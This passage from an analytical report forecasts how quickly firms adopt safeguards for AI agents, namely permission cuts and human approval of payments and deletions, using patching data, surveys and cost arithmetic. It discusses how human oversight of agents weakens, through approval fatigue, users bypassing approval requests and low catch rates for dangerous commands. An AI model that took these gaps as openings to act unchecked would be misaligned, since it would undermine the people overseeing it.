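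Setting up an agent's login and credentials takes one to ten days of engineering at 43% of organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*. If the wholesaler's engineer can spend two days a week cutting agents' permissions, that gives 26 days of work by day 90. If each agent's cut takes as long as the setup, 26 days is enough for two to 26 agents. The starting curve adds fewer than two agents by then, so the limit on the engineer's time does not lower it.

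### The arithmetic of a binding deadline

Suppose a government customer requires its suppliers to finish the permission cuts by day 90. The federal patch deadlines suggest that this would raise the day-90 forecast by 5 to 15 percentage points. Adding 5 to the low end and 15 to the high end gives 20–33%.

The high end would mean cutting the permissions of six more agents. At ten days each, that would take 60 days of engineering, more than twice what the wholesaler has. It could manage six only if each took about four days.

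The 63% improvement from Edwards is less suitable for this forecast because it is a ratio that depends on how many organisations would have acted anyway. Edwards calculates 56% for critical flaws with a one-week deadline, and Help Net Security's *Critical vulnerabilities take 4.5 months on average to remediate* gives 56% as the average for all deadlines. The table compares three ways of applying the federal result to a different starting rate.

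| On time without a deadline | Add 15 points | Multiply by 1.63 | Double the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 8% | 10% |
| 24% | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| 60% | 75% | 98% | 75% |
| 90% | 105% | 147% | 95% |

All three methods agree at a starting rate of 24%, roughly the rate among organisations without a binding deadline in Edwards's data. At 60%, using the ratio predicts almost perfect compliance, which no deadline in the patching record has achieved. At 90%, using the ratio or adding 15 points gives a rate above 100%. Doubling the odds (the chance of being on time divided by the chance of being late) never does. For the wholesaler, doubling the odds gives 26–31% on day 90, which is inside the forecast range. But the federal data come from patches, so the choice of method for agents is also a judgement.

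A customer that demands proof for all 40 agents should expect far fewer suppliers to comply, as happened when CISA required a full set of secure cloud settings.

If more than half of the agents pass the refusal test on day 90, the forecast with a deadline is much too low. If the share that passes is no higher than at similar firms without the deadline, the assumed effect of the deadline is wrong. If 40% or more pass by day 90 without a deadline, the forecast for that case is wrong, because permission cuts would then be spreading more like patches.

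### Human approval of payments and deletions

Timing starts on the day the wholesaler first lets 12 of its agents pay suppliers or delete records. The safeguard counts as in place if, on the day of the check, a named person must approve every payment and deletion before it goes through, so a firm that tried approval and dropped it doesn't count.

Agents can still do most of their work without asking for confirmation. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes agents for scientific computing that edit files freely inside a user's project. They need confirmation to write elsewhere or submit a job, and the operators have not let them do either without it.

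At the wholesaler, reviewing 60 requests a day at two minutes each takes two hours, or $80 of staff time. If the daily risk of an incident is 0.04% and an incident costs $400,000, the expected loss is $160 a day. Approval therefore pays for itself only if the approver stops at least half of the harmful actions.

That may be too much to expect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. They caught it 13.6% of the time, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. At a 13.6% catch rate, approval would save the wholesaler $22 a day. But the testers were not working on their own projects, and the test supports Anthropic's decision to replace these requests with automated review. A bookkeeper who can compare a payment with an invoice should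 do better.

The reference case for human approval is a control that takes effort each time it is used. Optional two-factor login is one such control, and its adoption gives a flat starting curve of 3–17%. Customers also increasingly have to opt in to human approval. Anthropic made automated review the default in Claude Code for most paid plans in August 2026 and announced the same change for most Claude apps in October, though it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

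| Human approval | Day 30 | Day 90 | Day 365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting curve | 3–17% | 3–17% | 3–17% |
| Ownership: the finance manager already signs off payments (judgement) | +25 | +25 | +25 |
| Recurring cost: staff tire of the requests (judgement) | 0 | −3 | −8 |
| Staff capacity: requests grow faster than the finance team (judgement) | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| **Forecast** | **28–42%** | **23–37%** | **16–30%** |
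| Effect if the vendor switches approval on by default (judgement) | +35 | +35 | +35 |
| **Forecast with the default** | **63–77%** | **58–72%** | **51–65%** |

This forecast falls over time because people often stop using approval. The Decoder reports that new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed approval requests or turned them off for shell commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. How closely people checked an agent depended partly on trust and time pressure, and the researchers warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference.

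The 35 points for a default allow for some firms switching it off. When Claude Code asked for approval by default, a quarter of interactive sessions still started with the requests bypassed.

A firm can test whether its approvers are paying attention by sending them ten fake payments with the wrong bank details. If half of the firms with approval switched on would catch at least eight, which is a judgement, only 29–36% of all firms would have a working safeguard on day 90, even with the default.

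The forecast without a default is wrong if the share with approval switched on rises between day 30 and day 365. If most approvers still catch nearly all the fake payments after a year, the allowance for inattention is too pessimistic.

### Common errors

Mixing start dates when measuring patch delay can change a forecast more than any of the adjustments above. Verizon found that 85% of KEV flaws were still unpatched 30 days after a patch became available, as Tenable reported in 2024. Qualys's curve for the same 12 months shows 35% of instances still open 28 days after the KEV listing. The count of vulnerable n8n copies that TechRadar reports for 11 January 2026 falls 54 days after the fix but 4 days after the advisory, which Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026) dates to 7 January.

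Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* found that in 2024 owners enforced IMDSv2 on 32% of all servers, but the average organisation enforced it on 47% of its own. The permission forecast uses the 32% figure, so it may be too low for a mid-sized firm.

Another error is to treat a policy, or a manager's confidence in it, as an installed safeguard. In a survey co-published by the security company Cequence, 94% of respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% enforced such limits. The 33% figure is ambiguous because Alger (2026), in *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access*, applies it to agents, while SecurityBrief UK applies it to organisations.

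Surveys also leave out organisations that don't answer or don't qualify. Cequence's survey covered 202 leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were already deploying or evaluating agents, so the wholesaler would not have qualified. Suppose a fifth of firms answer a survey, and 33% of those firms have a safeguard, compared with 15% of the rest. The true share is then 0.2 × 33% + 0.8 × 15%, or about 19%.

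Finally, a smooth curve can imply that everyone eventually adopts. On the exponential curve used for the vendor update, only 0.6% of machines are unpatched after two years, although *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* acknowledges that some systems may never get a patch. If the instances still open after a year in Qualys's data kept closing at the rate of the last 84 days, about 6% would be open after two years. Assuming full adoption produces a much larger error for human approval, which most firms may never adopt unless the vendor makes it the default.
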